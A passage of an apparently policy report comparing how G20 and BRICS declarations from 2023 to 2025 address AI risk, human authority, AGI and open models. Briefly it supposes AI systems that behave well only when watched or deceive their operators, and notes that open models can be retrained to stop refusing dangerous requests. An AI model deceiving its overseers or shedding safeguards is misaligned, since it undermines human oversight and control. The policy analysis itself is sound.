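
The 16 members accepted the same general language in New Delhi and again in November, when they also accepted several paragraphs on frontier AI. They evidently saw the two as compatible. Since they did not object to writing about catastrophic risk in November, a fixed national objection cannot explain why they left it out in New Delhi.

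Von der Leyen's speeches suggest the same. On 10 September she spoke to the G20 about "systemic societal risks". Three days later, in her annual address to the European Parliament, she quoted the warning about extinction, as ANSA reported. She needed nobody's consent for either speech, yet she used milder words at the G20. That may be chance, since her G20 remarks were very short, or she may have chosen her words to suit the audience.

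The forums differed in several ways, most obviously in their mandates. Frontier AI was the whole purpose of the Bletchley summit, while the G20 leaders described their group as a forum for economic cooperation and "not the platform to resolve geopolitical and security issues". Governments use this argument in negotiations. When the digital ministers met in Bengaluru, Russia refused to accept a paragraph on Ukraine because it lay outside the G20's mandate, and China said the meeting was not the right forum. But the rule is flexible, since the same New Delhi declaration has four paragraphs on terrorism, money laundering and arms trafficking.

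The two declarations also had different chairs. India wrote the first draft of the G20 declaration and Britain wrote the first draft of the Bletchley Declaration, and each had its own interests. In his November speech, Modi was speaking for himself, and he still chose to talk about deepfakes, even though his government had already accepted the Bletchley wording. This suggests that frontier risk was not a priority for India in any forum. Accepting another country's sentence in a non-binding text commits a government to little and does not show that it would propose the sentence itself.

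The G20's membership may also explain why the New Delhi text does not mention catastrophic harm. Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa helped to adopt the text but were not on the Bletchley list, and any of them could have blocked a sentence on such harm. There is no public sign that any of them did, or that anyone proposed one. Russia and South Africa had accepted the word "singularity" in the 2022 BRICS declaration, so a firm objection from either would be a little surprising.

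Finally, the G20 negotiators knew that an AI safety summit was coming at Bletchley Park. They could reasonably have left frontier risk to that summit, especially since they had a dispute over Ukraine to settle first. This explains the omission in 2023 better than it would explain one in later years.

The two declarations therefore show that the setting matters, but they cannot separate the forum's influence from its chair's. The chair seems at least as important as the forum's mandate, because the New Delhi text closely follows India's interests and the leaders readily included other security matters. A G20 declaration under a chair with different priorities would be a better test of the chair's influence.

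### The two 2023 declarations against the five questions

The study group does not count towards the BRICS answers, because it appears only in Xi's speech, not in the text the leaders adopted. For the G20, "appropriate human oversight" comes closest to a frontier risk, but this safeguard applies to any AI system, and the leaders did not say what might happen without it.

| Question | BRICS Johannesburg II Declaration, August 2023 | G20 New Delhi declaration, September 2023 |
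|---|---|---|
| 1. Any AI risk? | No: only the criminal misuse of digital technology in general | Yes: biases, privacy and safety, among others |
| 2. A frontier risk? | No | No: "safety" and "human oversight" without any severe harm |
| 3. The most capable models or their developers? | No | No: one approach for all AI |
| 4. A commitment to act on frontier risk? | No | No: only cooperation and "further discussions" on AI in general |
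| 5. A body, date or report for follow-up? | No | No: members will "endeavour to share information", with no body or deadline |

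## 2024: Brazil's G20 and Russia's BRICS summit

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI. The United States proposed one in March, and China proposed the other that summer. Drafters of G20 and BRICS declarations could therefore borrow wording that the whole UN membership had just accepted. G20 leaders, chaired by Brazil, lengthened their paragraph on AI and strengthened its safety vocabulary. BRICS leaders, chaired by Russia, returned to AI after skipping it in Johannesburg, but neither group named a severe harm from AI.

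### The American and Chinese resolutions

The American proposal became *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March. Brazil, South Africa and the UAE were among the draft's sponsors. Eventually 123 other countries co-sponsored it, including China, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

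The resolution covers only non-military AI. Governments recognised that badly designed or malicious AI could widen digital divides, reinforce bias, undermine privacy and distort information. The list ends with "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors", the closest the resolution comes to frontier risk.

Some of their recommendations would suit frontier AI well. They encouraged developers and governments to test systems for risks before deployment, to let users and outsiders report misuse and incidents, and to share information about the risks of AI, "including advanced artificial intelligence systems". They also called on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. But they did not mention catastrophe or loss of control. The American representative who introduced the text was apparently blunter, noting "many existential challenges" from AI, according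 to the United Nations summary of the meeting.

President Joe Biden had used the words "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the title of an October 2023 executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the US government. In the UN resolution, the same words cover a range of qualities, including being reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of privacy and "sustainable development oriented". A government could therefore accept the phrase without accepting that very capable models need special treatment.

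The UN General Assembly then adopted China's proposal, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), on 1 July. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that it had more than 140 sponsors and American support. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American resolution "more general" and said China's focused on capacity building, meaning help for poorer countries to develop and use AI themselves.

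That help includes training courses, joint laboratories, technology transfer and money. Governments also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Around the same time, Fu criticised a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI, so China probably had such restrictions in mind. On risk, the governments said that improper or malicious AI "could pose potential risks and challenges", and elsewhere mentioned algorithmic bias and the potential risks of open models. They did not ask for testing or incident reporting.

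### Which phrases the G20 and BRICS took over

The G20 and BRICS adopted three texts within five months of the Chinese resolution. G20 digital ministers adopted the *Maceió Ministerial Declaration on Digital Inclusion for All* (2024) on 13 September. BRICS leaders adopted the *Kazan Declaration* (2024) on 23 October, and G20 leaders adopted the *Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration* (2024) at their meeting on 18 and 19 November.

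| Wording in the UN resolutions | Where it came from | Where it reappears |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | American resolution, repeated in the Chinese one | Maceió and Rio |
| "Content authentication and provenance mechanisms" that help users spot manipulation | American | Maceió, on disinformation |
| Disparities in "conditions, possibilities and capacities" | American | Maceió, on digital divides |
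| Avoiding "discriminatory or biased applications and outcomes" | American | Maceió, on training data |
| Helping countries use "data and compute resources" | American | Maceió, on capacity building |
| "New opportunities for socioeconomic development" | Chinese | Kazan |
| An "important role" for the UN | Chinese, on capacity building | Kazan, on global AI governance |

The digital ministers borrowed a good deal from the American resolution, mainly its passages on development, bias and false content. They left out its recommendations on incident reporting and testing before deployment and its reference to advanced systems, which were the parts most relevant to frontier risk. No G20 country had blocked those parts at the UN, so unfamiliar or disputed wording cannot easily explain the omission. The ministers had chosen inequality as their theme for AI, and they copied the passages that fitted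 it.

BRICS leaders in Kazan copied half a sentence from the Chinese resolution. The full sentence has a clause on AI's opportunities and then, after "while recognizing also", a clause on its risks. The leaders used the first clause almost word for word, including a missing comma, and left out the second, though they had listed some risks of their own in the previous paragraph. They did not describe AI as "safe, secure and trustworthy", although China had put the phrase in its resolution.

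The Maceió ministers acknowledged both resolutions by name. BRICS leaders welcomed only the Chinese one, and G20 leaders mentioned neither. Russia, which wrote the first Kazan draft, had little reason to promote an American initiative. A less political explanation is that the BRICS passage was about capacity building, so the Chinese resolution was the obvious one to cite.

### Inequality, work and disinformation

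Brazil's three priorities for its G20 year were social inclusion and hunger, sustainable development, and reform of global institutions. These shaped what the members wrote about AI. At Maceió, the ministers titled their AI chapter "Artificial Intelligence for Inclusive Sustainable Development and Inequality Reduction", and the only AI risk they noted "with concern" was that it might widen digital divides. They wanted joint research, open-source technology and "voluntary" technology transfer. They also kept the condition in the two UN resolutions that technology transfer be "on mutually agreed terms". Each condition left companies and governments with advanced technology free to refuse.

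An annex on the resources countries need for AI is similar. In it, the ministers warned that AI without "suitable guardrails" could worsen societal biases, economic inequalities and digital divides. They reported that few G20 countries had a detailed way to measure their total spending on AI research. They also called safe, secure and trustworthy AI a growing "cornerstone" of national strategies, but did not explain what governments were doing to achieve it.

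The ministers committed to "risk-based" AI policies, a term the Bletchley governments had also used. In the same sentence, they called for policy that was "development-oriented" and "innovation-friendly". A risk-based policy puts stricter rules on more dangerous uses or systems, so members could apply it to frontier models, but the ministers did not propose that.

Disinformation got the most detailed treatment of any danger. G20 Brasil (2024), the presidency's website, reported that G20 ministers were addressing it in a declaration for the first time. The ministers said that new technologies such as AI had "dramatically" increased the speed, scale and reach of false information and hate speech. They wanted AI that selects, moderates or generates content to be auditable and have human oversight. Leaders in New Delhi had raised human oversight in relation to AI in general. The ministers now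 applied it to a specific problem, but one very different from the risk that a system might escape its operators' control.

In Rio the leaders repeated the ministers' sentence on disinformation with two changes. They removed a remark that economic incentives made the problem worse and replaced "seek to work with platforms" with "will work with platforms". The leaders singled out companies that spread content for transparency and responsibility and asked nothing comparable of those that build the most capable models, although some companies do both.

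The leaders also devoted a paragraph to work. They saw "ethical concerns and risks" for workers' rights and well-being, encouraged employers to consult staff about new technology, and repeated a goal of halving the digital gap between men and women by 2030. They welcomed a decision by labour ministers to write guidelines for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI at work. Biden's order had used the same phrase thirteen months earlier, but in discussions of work, safety mostly means fair treatment and decent conditions.

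The G20's civil society, labour, think tank and women's groups (C20, L20, T20 and W20) had used the phrase in much the same way. In their *São Luís Declaration* (2024), they told G20 governments that safe, secure and trustworthy AI could be "pivotal" for the UN's development goals. Blanchet (2024), in *The role of social participation in the inclusion of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the presidency's website, describes AI in the Rio declaration as a central issue for sustainable development and human rights. This description is fair, and it does not mention frontier risk.

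### The Rio paragraph beside New Delhi's

Paragraph 77 of the Rio declaration, the successor to the New Delhi paragraph on AI, has about 230 words, up from about 160, even though the leaders made fewer commitments overall. *The Rio Summit's Solid Decision-Making Performance* (Kirton and Warren, 2024) counts 174 commitments in Rio and 242 in New Delhi.

| Subject | New Delhi, 2023 | Rio de Janeiro, 2024 |
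|---|---|---|
| Opening | AI "promises prosperity" | Unchanged |
| Purpose | "The public good" | "For good and for all", from New Delhi's own heading |
| Desired kind of AI | "Responsible" | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" |
| Issues to address | Eleven, from human rights to data protection | The same eleven, plus data governance |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | An opportunity, with unspecified "challenges" |
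| Regulation | "Pro-innovation": maximise benefits, take risks into account | "Pro-innovation": "limit risks" while allowing benefits |
| International governance | Cooperation and "further discussions" | The same, with the voices of developed and developing countries |
| United Nations | No role in AI cooperation | A role "alongside other existing fora" |
| Digital divides | Not in the AI paragraph | A call for capacity building |
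| Information on using AI | Members will try to share it | Dropped |
| Development goals | A separate promise on responsible AI | Moved: now in the sentence on the UN and in the paragraph on work |
| Earlier texts | G20 AI Principles | G20 AI Principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics |

The new wording on regulation is the most interesting change for frontier risk. The leaders put risk first, promised an approach that would "limit" it, and no longer referred only to risks from *using* AI, as they had in New Delhi. The wording can therefore cover a system that is dangerous because of how its developers built it. But the leaders also softened the commitment, promising only to "seek to promote" such an approach.

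The change from "responsible" to "safe, secure, and trustworthy" probably means less than it seems to. The leaders said that, to ensure safe AI, members must address a list of issues that includes "safety", but they did not say what AI should be safe from. This circularity suggests that somebody replaced the words at the start of the sentence and left New Delhi's list as it was.

The paragraph also moved. India's declaration had put AI in a chapter on technology and digital public infrastructure. The Rio declaration put it at the end of the chapter on reforming global institutions, after the United Nations, the development banks and the trading system. The new position grouped AI with questions about who makes international rules, which fits Brazil's third priority, as does the new phrase about the voices of developing countries.

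The G20 leaders gave the UN a modest role in AI governance. They "recognize" its role alongside that of other forums, which could include the OECD, the G7 or the series of AI safety summits that began at Bletchley and continued in Seoul in May 2024. At Maceió, the digital ministers had looked forward to a report by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI and hoped for a good outcome from the talks on a Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. The leaders mentioned neither document, although both had appeared by the time they met and the Compact included plans for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

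As follow-up, the G20 leaders looked forward to discussions in a "High-Level Initiative/Task-Force" on AI and innovation under South Africa's presidency in 2025. The slash suggests that members had not settled what kind of body it would be, and the leaders gave it no mandate on severe risk.

The Rio declaration supports the idea that the chair's priorities matter. Most of the additions concern inequality, work, disinformation or global institutions, all priorities for Brazil. This evidence is limited, because India and Brazil both approached AI mainly through development, and much of the AI paragraph repeated language agreed the year before. The declaration mentions nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change elsewhere, so the G20's economic mandate did not keep large-scale dangers out of the text.

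### AI in the Kazan declaration

Of the Kazan declaration's 134 paragraphs, one deals mainly with AI and another covers AI among other digital subjects. The Johannesburg declaration had no AI language, so the natural comparison is with the 2022 Beijing declaration.

In Kazan the leaders listed different risks: "malicious use, misinformation, privacy leakage, prejudice and discrimination". The list no longer included employment or human-robot interaction. It also omitted singularity, which BRICS communications ministers had kept a month earlier. There is no public explanation for its removal, and the leaders' drafters may simply have started from another source.

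"Malicious use" is new and arguably more useful than an unexplained "singularity". It could cover fraud or fake videos as well as using a model to attack a power grid or design a weapon. The leaders gave no example or indication of scale.

The BRICS leaders were more ambitious about governance than in Beijing, where they had asked only for a comparative study. They now encouraged dialogue "with a view to establishing an effective global governance framework", based on broad consensus. A month later, G20 leaders promised only further discussions. The BRICS framework was meant to boost national economies, reduce the listed risks, improve people's lives and bridge digital divides. It covered AI as a whole and did not treat severe risk separately.

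The leaders also supported an "important role" for the UN in global AI governance, without the G20's reference to other forums. This appeals to developing countries because all of them have a seat at the UN. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made this argument in Kazan, telling the summit that the Global Digital Compact would "give every country a seat at the AI table", according to UN Geneva (2024). BRICS leaders did not mention the Compact in their declaration either.

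In another paragraph, the leaders linked AI to data ownership. They wanted a "fair and equitable" global framework that would share the benefits of data, including financial ones, with developing countries. This is a fairly pure example of the fair-access view of AI, since the leaders worried that others would profit from a resource their countries helped to produce.

The leaders again treated security separately from AI. They wrote about weapons of mass destruction in the hands of terrorists, the malicious use of digital technology and the communication devices that exploded in Beirut that September, but did not mention AI in any of these passages.

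The AI study group that Xi had announced in 2023 first appeared in a BRICS leaders' declaration in 2024. The leaders called it "established" and encouraged consultations through it. In the next paragraph, they noted that draft terms of reference for BRICS study groups were still being discussed and encouraged the groups "to start working".

### Russia's proposals for BRICS cooperation

In January, TV BRICS's *Ethics in the field of AI is on the agenda* (2024) reported that President Vladimir Putin had ordered his government to put ethical standards for AI on the agenda of Russia's BRICS chairmanship. The order followed a Moscow AI conference in November 2023, according to *AI in the BRICS countries* on Russia's national AI portal. The portal also lists Ethiopia and South Africa as having joined Russia's own AI code of ethics. In Kazan, BRICS leaders did not mention that code or use the word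 "ethics" about AI.

By October the emphasis had shifted to competition. Five days before the leaders adopted their declaration, the Kremlin (2024) reported that the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state investor, had suggested an AI alliance to secure "leading positions of BRICS states". Important members of the BRICS Business Council supported the idea. The fund pointed to existing projects with China on computer vision, with the UAE on automated oil and gas production, and with India on farming.

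The Kazan declaration does not mention the alliance, which was therefore a Russian project that BRICS had not agreed to. In the same declaration, the leaders welcomed a Russian plan for a grain exchange and took note of another for an investment arbitration centre. Russia may not have proposed the alliance to other governments in time, or some of them may not have wanted it.

In December, Putin announced an AI Alliance Network of national associations and development institutions from BRICS and other interested countries. Reuters' *Russia teams up with BRICS to create AI alliance, Putin says* (2024) described it as a bid to challenge American dominance. In the speech, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn also covered, Putin said Russia had to take part "on equal terms in the global race to create strong artificial intelligence". "Strong" AI is an older term for something close to AGI, so Putin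 was thinking about far more capable systems, but in this remark he treated them as an opportunity Russia might miss.

Xi told the Kazan summit that China had recently launched a China-BRICS centre for AI development and cooperation, according to *BRICS Summit Special* from Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter on Chinese official media. He presented it as a way to "unleash the dividends of AI development". The declaration does not mention the centre, whose stated purpose, like that of the Russian alliance, was to build more AI.

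### The Rio and Kazan answers to the five questions

The phrase "malicious use" in the Kazan declaration comes closest to a frontier risk, but it is too broad to count as one. For the Rio declaration, the answer to the fifth question is yes, but only for AI in general.

| Question | G20 Rio declaration, November 2024 | BRICS Kazan declaration, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Any AI risk? | Yes: disinformation, bias, privacy and harm to workers, among others | Yes: malicious use, misinformation, privacy and discrimination |
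| 2. A frontier risk? | No: "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, without any severe harm | No: "malicious use", without severity or examples |
| 3. The most capable models or their developers? | No: generative AI is a type of system, whatever its capability | No |
| 4. A commitment to act on frontier risk? | No: members will "seek to promote" an approach that limits AI risks in general | No: members "encourage" dialogue on AI in general |
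| 5. A body, date or report for follow-up? | Yes: an AI initiative or task force under South Africa in 2025 | Partly: a study group, with no deadline |

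## July 2025: the BRICS leaders' statement on AI governance

The long declaration that BRICS leaders adopted in Kazan in October 2024 had one main paragraph on AI. Less than nine months later, in Rio de Janeiro, they adopted a separate text of about 2,000 words, the *BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Lack of space might explain why earlier texts left out severe harm, but it does little to explain the same omission in a statement devoted to AI.

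The leaders asked for human authority over AI and for protection against its malicious use. They also included a paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, though the term has no agreed definition. They saw inequality and technological dependence as dangers of AGI but did not mention losing control of it.

### How Brazil brought the statement about

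Brazil chaired the G20 in 2024 and BRICS in 2025, with much the same message about AI. In February, Brazil argued in its concept note for the year that a few companies or countries should not control the technology's development, as Patrick reported in *Brics summit to tackle AI governance, global health and financial reform*. The United States had just refused to sign an international declaration on "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI, and Vice-President J.D. Vance had warned that too much oversight could stifle innovation.

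President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva presented the plan to the sherpas on 26 February, saying that AI "must not become the monopoly of a few countries and a few companies" (*Speech by President Lula at the opening of the First Meeting*). The only specific danger he described was that large corporations might use disinformation to "silence and destabilize entire nations". He announced that Brazil would propose a leaders' declaration on the "Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Development". Ambassadors from eleven countries endorsed Brazil's priorities, including AI governance, according to Mustafa's *Brasil leads first BRICS Sherpa meeting with unanimous support for its priorities*.

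BRICS Brasil's *BRICS negotiators advance declarations on health, climate change, and artificial intelligence* records that the sherpas met again in April and from 30 June to 4 July. The leaders adopted the statement two days later, after what Luca Belli (2025) calls "extensive negotiations" in *How are BRICS countries building AI sovereignty?*. By then, "Global" had been added to the title and "for Development" removed. The content had not changed much, since the leaders' first sentence calls AI "a milestone opportunity to boost development".

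Brazil was probably not the only influence. The headline of Trivium China's *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (2025) points to the similarity with China's proposals. But Brazil had announced the main themes in February and had written about several of them as G20 chair, so the similarity does not show that China drafted them. The origin of the AGI paragraph is less clear. Lula did not mention AGI in his February speech, so another member may have proposed it, or Brazilian officials may have added it later.

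### Five parts and 21 paragraphs

The statement has a short introduction followed by 21 paragraphs with headings, grouped into five parts. Three paragraphs deal with multilateralism and digital sovereignty, six with markets, data and access to technology, five with equity and sustainable development, and five with ethical and trustworthy AI. The last part, "The Road Ahead", has two paragraphs, on AGI and on future cooperation.

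These titles are only a rough guide to the content, because the part on ethical AI covers both stereotypes in training data and computer attacks. Sorting the paragraphs by their main subject gives a better idea of the balance:

| Main subject | Paragraphs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Access, development, sovereignty or a say in the rules | The UN's role; collaborative governance; digital sovereignty; fair competition; data governance; access to technology; openness; international standards; availability to all; sustainable development; a fair AI landscape | 11 |
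| A particular social, economic or environmental harm | Intellectual property; the environment; work; education; cultural inclusion; bias; disinformation | 7 |
| Safety or human control | "Public Interest Comes First"; "Safety and Trust must be Inherent to AI Systems" | 2 |
| AGI | "A Prudent Approach is Needed Towards AGI" | 1 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The paragraph on collaborative governance is mostly about who should take part, and the one on intellectual property also includes a request for a balance that allows technology transfer. Moving either paragraph would change the first number by one, but the number of safety paragraphs would stay at two, or three if AGI counts as a safety subject.

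The leaders called the contents "guidelines" and limited them strictly to "the non-military domain", which excludes autonomous weapons and any other use of AI by armed forces. This limit was not unusual, since the American resolution at the UN in 2024 had it too. But it does not explain why the leaders left out non-military frontier risks, such as a criminal using a model to attack a power grid or a company losing control of a civilian system.

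### The main demands

In Kazan, BRICS leaders had supported an "important role" for the UN. In Rio they wanted it at the core of global AI governance, though they accepted "complementary roles" for regional and multi-stakeholder frameworks. They wrote that fragmentation and duplication "must be avoided at all costs" and complained that the growing number of governance initiatives could make existing inequalities worse. They didn't name anyone, but they may have had in mind the G7's Hiroshima Process and the summits that began at Bletchley, which were among the places where governments were discussing frontier risk.

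The leaders also promised to help set up two UN bodies that governments were still negotiating: a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met exactly a year after the statement, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

The leaders say digital sovereignty includes every country's right to write its own rules for AI, build its own research capacity and become more technologically independent. They list protecting citizens "from AI risks" last. In *Political and Legal Aspects of BRICS Cooperation*, Agonnoude, Glebov and Maslov (2026) explain why such a principle can unite very different governments. They call it an "overlapping consensus", in which each member accepts a general idea because it can interpret it to fit its own policy. China regulates AI strictly and controls content, India prefers light rules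 that help start-ups, Brazil stresses human rights, and Russia wants to replace foreign technology. But the principle offers little guidance when a model from one country harms people in another, which could well happen in a severe accident or cyberattack.

The leaders wrote that all countries have the right to "benefit from, develop, and use AI". They wanted cooperation to make "critical components", presumably mainly advanced chips, easier to obtain. They also wanted to remove barriers to finance for AI research, and mentioned development banks as a source of support for poorer countries. They encouraged open-source development, in which people publish their work for others to use and change.

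The demand about technical standards is less prominent but matters for safety. The leaders wanted governments, standards organisations and UN agencies to help write the standards, and did not want the standards to become "barriers to market entry for smaller companies and developing economies". Requiring developers to pay experts to test a model for dangerous abilities could be such a barrier, since rich companies can afford the tests more easily. The leaders did not discuss when a danger would justify the cost.

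The leaders were more specific about some everyday harms. They asked for "independent audit mechanisms" to counter bias, and warned that disinformation using realistic fake content could lead to "incitement of social unrest". They used the word "concerned" only about the risk that people might rely on AI too much and think less well as a result. Evidently BRICS governments could agree on detailed language about risk, including outside checks, but they asked for no audit of a model's ability to help with weapons or evade human control.

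### Human authority, long-term risks and misuse

In "Public Interest Comes First", the leaders promised to foster a "harmonious human-machine relationship, with ultimate authority and oversight from humans". They wanted developers to keep building AI as a tool that extends human abilities, and said they would "prioritize human supervision", transparency and accountability.

This is stronger than the G20's wording. Ultimate authority means that people make the final decision, which is what someone worried about losing control of very capable systems would want. "Appropriate human oversight", the phrase in the G20's New Delhi and Rio declarations, could mean only that an official sometimes checks a decision.

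But the leaders did not mention what might prevent the result they wanted. The Bletchley governments had at least mentioned alignment with human intent as a source of control problems. The BRICS leaders wrote as if governments could secure human authority mainly through policy, by giving supervision priority. That approach makes sense for a system that recommends who should receive a welfare payment, but it helps less with one that has learned to behave well only when somebody is watching.

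"Safety and Trust must be Inherent to AI Systems" has four sentences. In the first, the leaders acknowledge the need for safe, ethical, trustworthy and responsible AI. In the second, they say countries must promote innovation and access while dealing with "both immediate and long-term risks", in line with their own policies and security concerns. "Long-term risks" is the phrase most likely to include loss of control, and people who discuss catastrophic AI risk often use similar words. But the phrase could equally refer to unemployment or the loss of languages. The sentence also puts access before the risks, and its ending lets each government decide what addressing the risks requires.

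The third sentence reaffirms the importance of protecting against "malicious uses of AI technologies". BRICS leaders had listed malicious use in Kazan without an example. This time they gave four in the final sentence: "fraud, computer attacks, cybercrimes, or data manipulation". They did not single out severe computer attacks, such as AI-assisted attacks on essential services, which are a standard example of frontier risk. The other examples suggest ordinary crime. The leaders did not mention biological or chemical weapons.

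The final sentence also contains the statement's most practical safety request, that developers design AI systems carefully to allow the "effective detection and prevention of misuse". This goes further than the G20's list of "issues" because it describes something a developer could do. But the request also covers "other information and communications technologies", and it includes no test, threshold or authority for checking whether developers comply.

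### The paragraph on AGI

The AGI paragraph is only 65 words long. The leaders call it "crucial" that AGI research be ethical and that AGI be used responsibly and "in a trusted manner". The aim is to help speed up economic growth, especially in emerging markets and developing countries (EMDCs), and to address economic and social problems. They warn that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" could worsen inequality and create "new forms of technological dependence", which would raise "serious challenges to sustainable development".

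The warning in the second sentence is conditional because it begins with "if". Read literally, it means the leaders named no danger from an AGI that many countries share. But a very capable system might deceive its operators or help somebody make a weapon, no matter who owned it. In 2022 the leaders had included "singularity" among their concerns without explaining it. In 2025 they wrote far more about AI but did not mention loss of control as a danger.

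The AGI paragraph could still be read as a safety clause. Its heading calls for a "prudent approach", which would be an odd choice for governments that saw AGI only as an opportunity. The leaders also gave AGI its own paragraph, presumably because they thought it raised problems that ordinary AI did not. They had already asked for ultimate human authority and attention to long-term risks a few paragraphs earlier, so they may have seen no need to repeat themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Focus* (Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa, 2025), an analysis for the Brazilian organisation Data Privacy Brasil, says that BRICS "expresses concern" over the development of AGI.

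Nearly all the caution is in the heading, which weakens this reading. "Ethically" and "responsibly" could describe research on any technology, and the only problem the leaders then described was unequal ownership. In the earlier paragraphs, they discussed AI in general and did not say what very capable systems might do. Rodrigues and her co-authors do not describe a fear of losing control either. Their next sentence is about distributing AI governance, policy and research more fairly among countries.

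The clause can be read as being about development because the hoped-for benefit is growth, the harms are inequality and dependence, and sustainable development is what suffers. The warning also closely follows Lula's February speech about a monopoly of "a few countries and a few companies". The drafters changed this phrase to "a few actors", possibly because China is one of the countries most likely to build AGI.

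*Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the "security imperatives" for BRICS as escaping technological constraints and other countries' monopoly on rules. If security means this, then depending on a foreign AGI is a security problem, and a government could sincerely call for prudence on security grounds, as such a clause does, without thinking about a system that nobody controls.

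One objection to the development reading is that a consensus text contains only what every member could accept, and some members said more elsewhere. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE had all accepted the Bletchley language on catastrophic harm. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that later in 2025 a Chinese representative told the UN Security Council that AI should stay under human control at all times and that countries should cooperate to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing it. The AGI paragraph therefore probably understates what some of these governments thought.

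That is a good reason not to treat the paragraph as evidence of indifference. But it is still a development clause with a cautious heading rather than a safety clause, because any members that wanted to say more did not get it into the text. The paragraph may still be useful to someone who wants stronger language later, because Russia, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia and Iran, none of which is on the Bletchley list, have now accepted AGI as a subject for a leaders' text.

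### Whether concentrated control is a frontier risk

This conclusion assumes that having AGI in a few hands is not itself a frontier risk. Some researchers who study catastrophic risk worry that a small group controlling very capable AI could do without the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers have always needed. Such a group might seize power or keep it indefinitely. That would be severe harm through deliberate misuse, which fits the definition of frontier risk used here. The phrase "a few actors" is broad enough to include such a group.

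The worry also has an economic version, which is much closer to what the BRICS leaders wrote. If AGI can do most valuable work and companies in two countries own it, other countries could lose jobs, tax revenue and most of their bargaining power, and would have to buy an essential service on whatever terms the owners set. This might harm a poor country more than many accidents would.

The economic harm, however, would come from systems that work as their owners intend, without misuse, loss of control or technical failure. A definition of frontier risk that included this harm would also cover much ordinary criticism of large technology companies, and would no longer distinguish the BRICS statement from the Bletchley Declaration. But a definition that leaves it out fits the concerns of countries that already have leading AI companies better than those of countries that do not, and a reader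 in Ethiopia, for example, could fairly object to it.

In the 2025 statement, the leaders connected concentration to inequality, dependence and sustainable development. They did not mention anyone seizing power or escaping accountability, or consider what a government might do to its own people with AGI. Elsewhere, they emphasised the "fundamental and leading role of governments" and each country's right to its own rules. Belli, who is broadly sympathetic to AI sovereignty, warns that governments can use it to pursue "securitisation and control agendas", and gives Russia as the example.

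The two kinds of danger also need opposite remedies. Spreading AGI widely would make it harder for a small group to dominate everyone else, but it would also give more people access to dangerous abilities. Restricting it would do the reverse. The leaders did not discuss this trade-off, although it affects one of their main demands.

### Open models and the prevention of misuse

An open model is one that others can download, run on their own computers and change. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, block users or withdraw the model, but a developer can do none of this with a copy that somebody has already downloaded. Users can also retrain an open model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The leaders' call for open models is therefore in tension with their call for AI that allows the "effective detection and prevention of misuse".

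The BRICS leaders gave a partial answer to the concern that open models help attackers, saying that openness allows researchers and others to "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" safe systems. Outsiders can indeed find faults that a company has missed or would rather not publish. But scrutiny works best against errors and bias, which developers can correct in the next version. It does less against misuse, because a criminal can keep using the old version. Open models also help defenders, such as a hospital that wants to check its own software and cannot afford a commercial service. How much this offsets the help to attackers depends on the model and on how quickly defenders can fix the faults they find.

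The leaders may also have been thinking of fairly harmless models. They encouraged "resource-efficient, specialized, and open foundational models", which could mean models with all three qualities or three different kinds of model. (A foundation model, the more usual term, is a large model that people adapt to many tasks.) A small model that identifies crop diseases is of little use to an attacker, so publishing it creates no real conflict. But the leaders' complaint about concentrated AGI suggests that they would also want to share the most capable systems, where the conflict is serious.

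Governments can reduce the conflict without giving up on openness by asking developers to test models before publishing them, release them in stages, or hold back only those with certain dangerous abilities. The leaders suggested none of these measures. They wanted open-source development to be "in line with national policies and priorities", which leaves governments free to set limits, but they did not ask governments to set any. In Kazan, BRICS leaders had welcomed the Chinese-sponsored UN resolution of 2024, which mentioned the potential risks of open models, but in Rio they recommended open models without mentioning those risks.

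The question has since come up within BRICS. In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* carried an article on whether it is safe for China to open-source its best models, and mentioned the staged release of a Chinese model.

### AI in the main summit declaration

The leaders also adopted the Rio de Janeiro Declaration, which covers the whole BRICS agenda in 126 paragraphs. Only paragraph 16 is entirely about AI, which also comes up more briefly in eight others.

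Paragraph 16 of the declaration mostly summarizes the AI statement's introduction, with a few changes. AI is a way to a "more equitable future" in the statement and a "more prosperous future" in the declaration. The statement calls for global governance that meets the needs of all countries, "especially those of the Global South", and the declaration replaces "especially" with "including". Both changes slightly reduce the emphasis on redistribution. The leaders refer to "potential risks" in the paragraph but do not name any, and the declaration does not mention AGI.

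In shorter mentions of AI, the leaders recognised that it could displace workers and increase inequality, and that companies might misuse cultural knowledge to train models. They supported the ethical use of AI in health systems and wanted public auditors to use it while keeping the risks low. They also acknowledged a high-level forum on AI in Brasília, organised by the China-BRICS centre that Xi had presented in Kazan. The AI study group had adopted its terms of reference almost two years after Xi announced the group in Johannesburg, and the leaders looked forward to "concrete outcomes".

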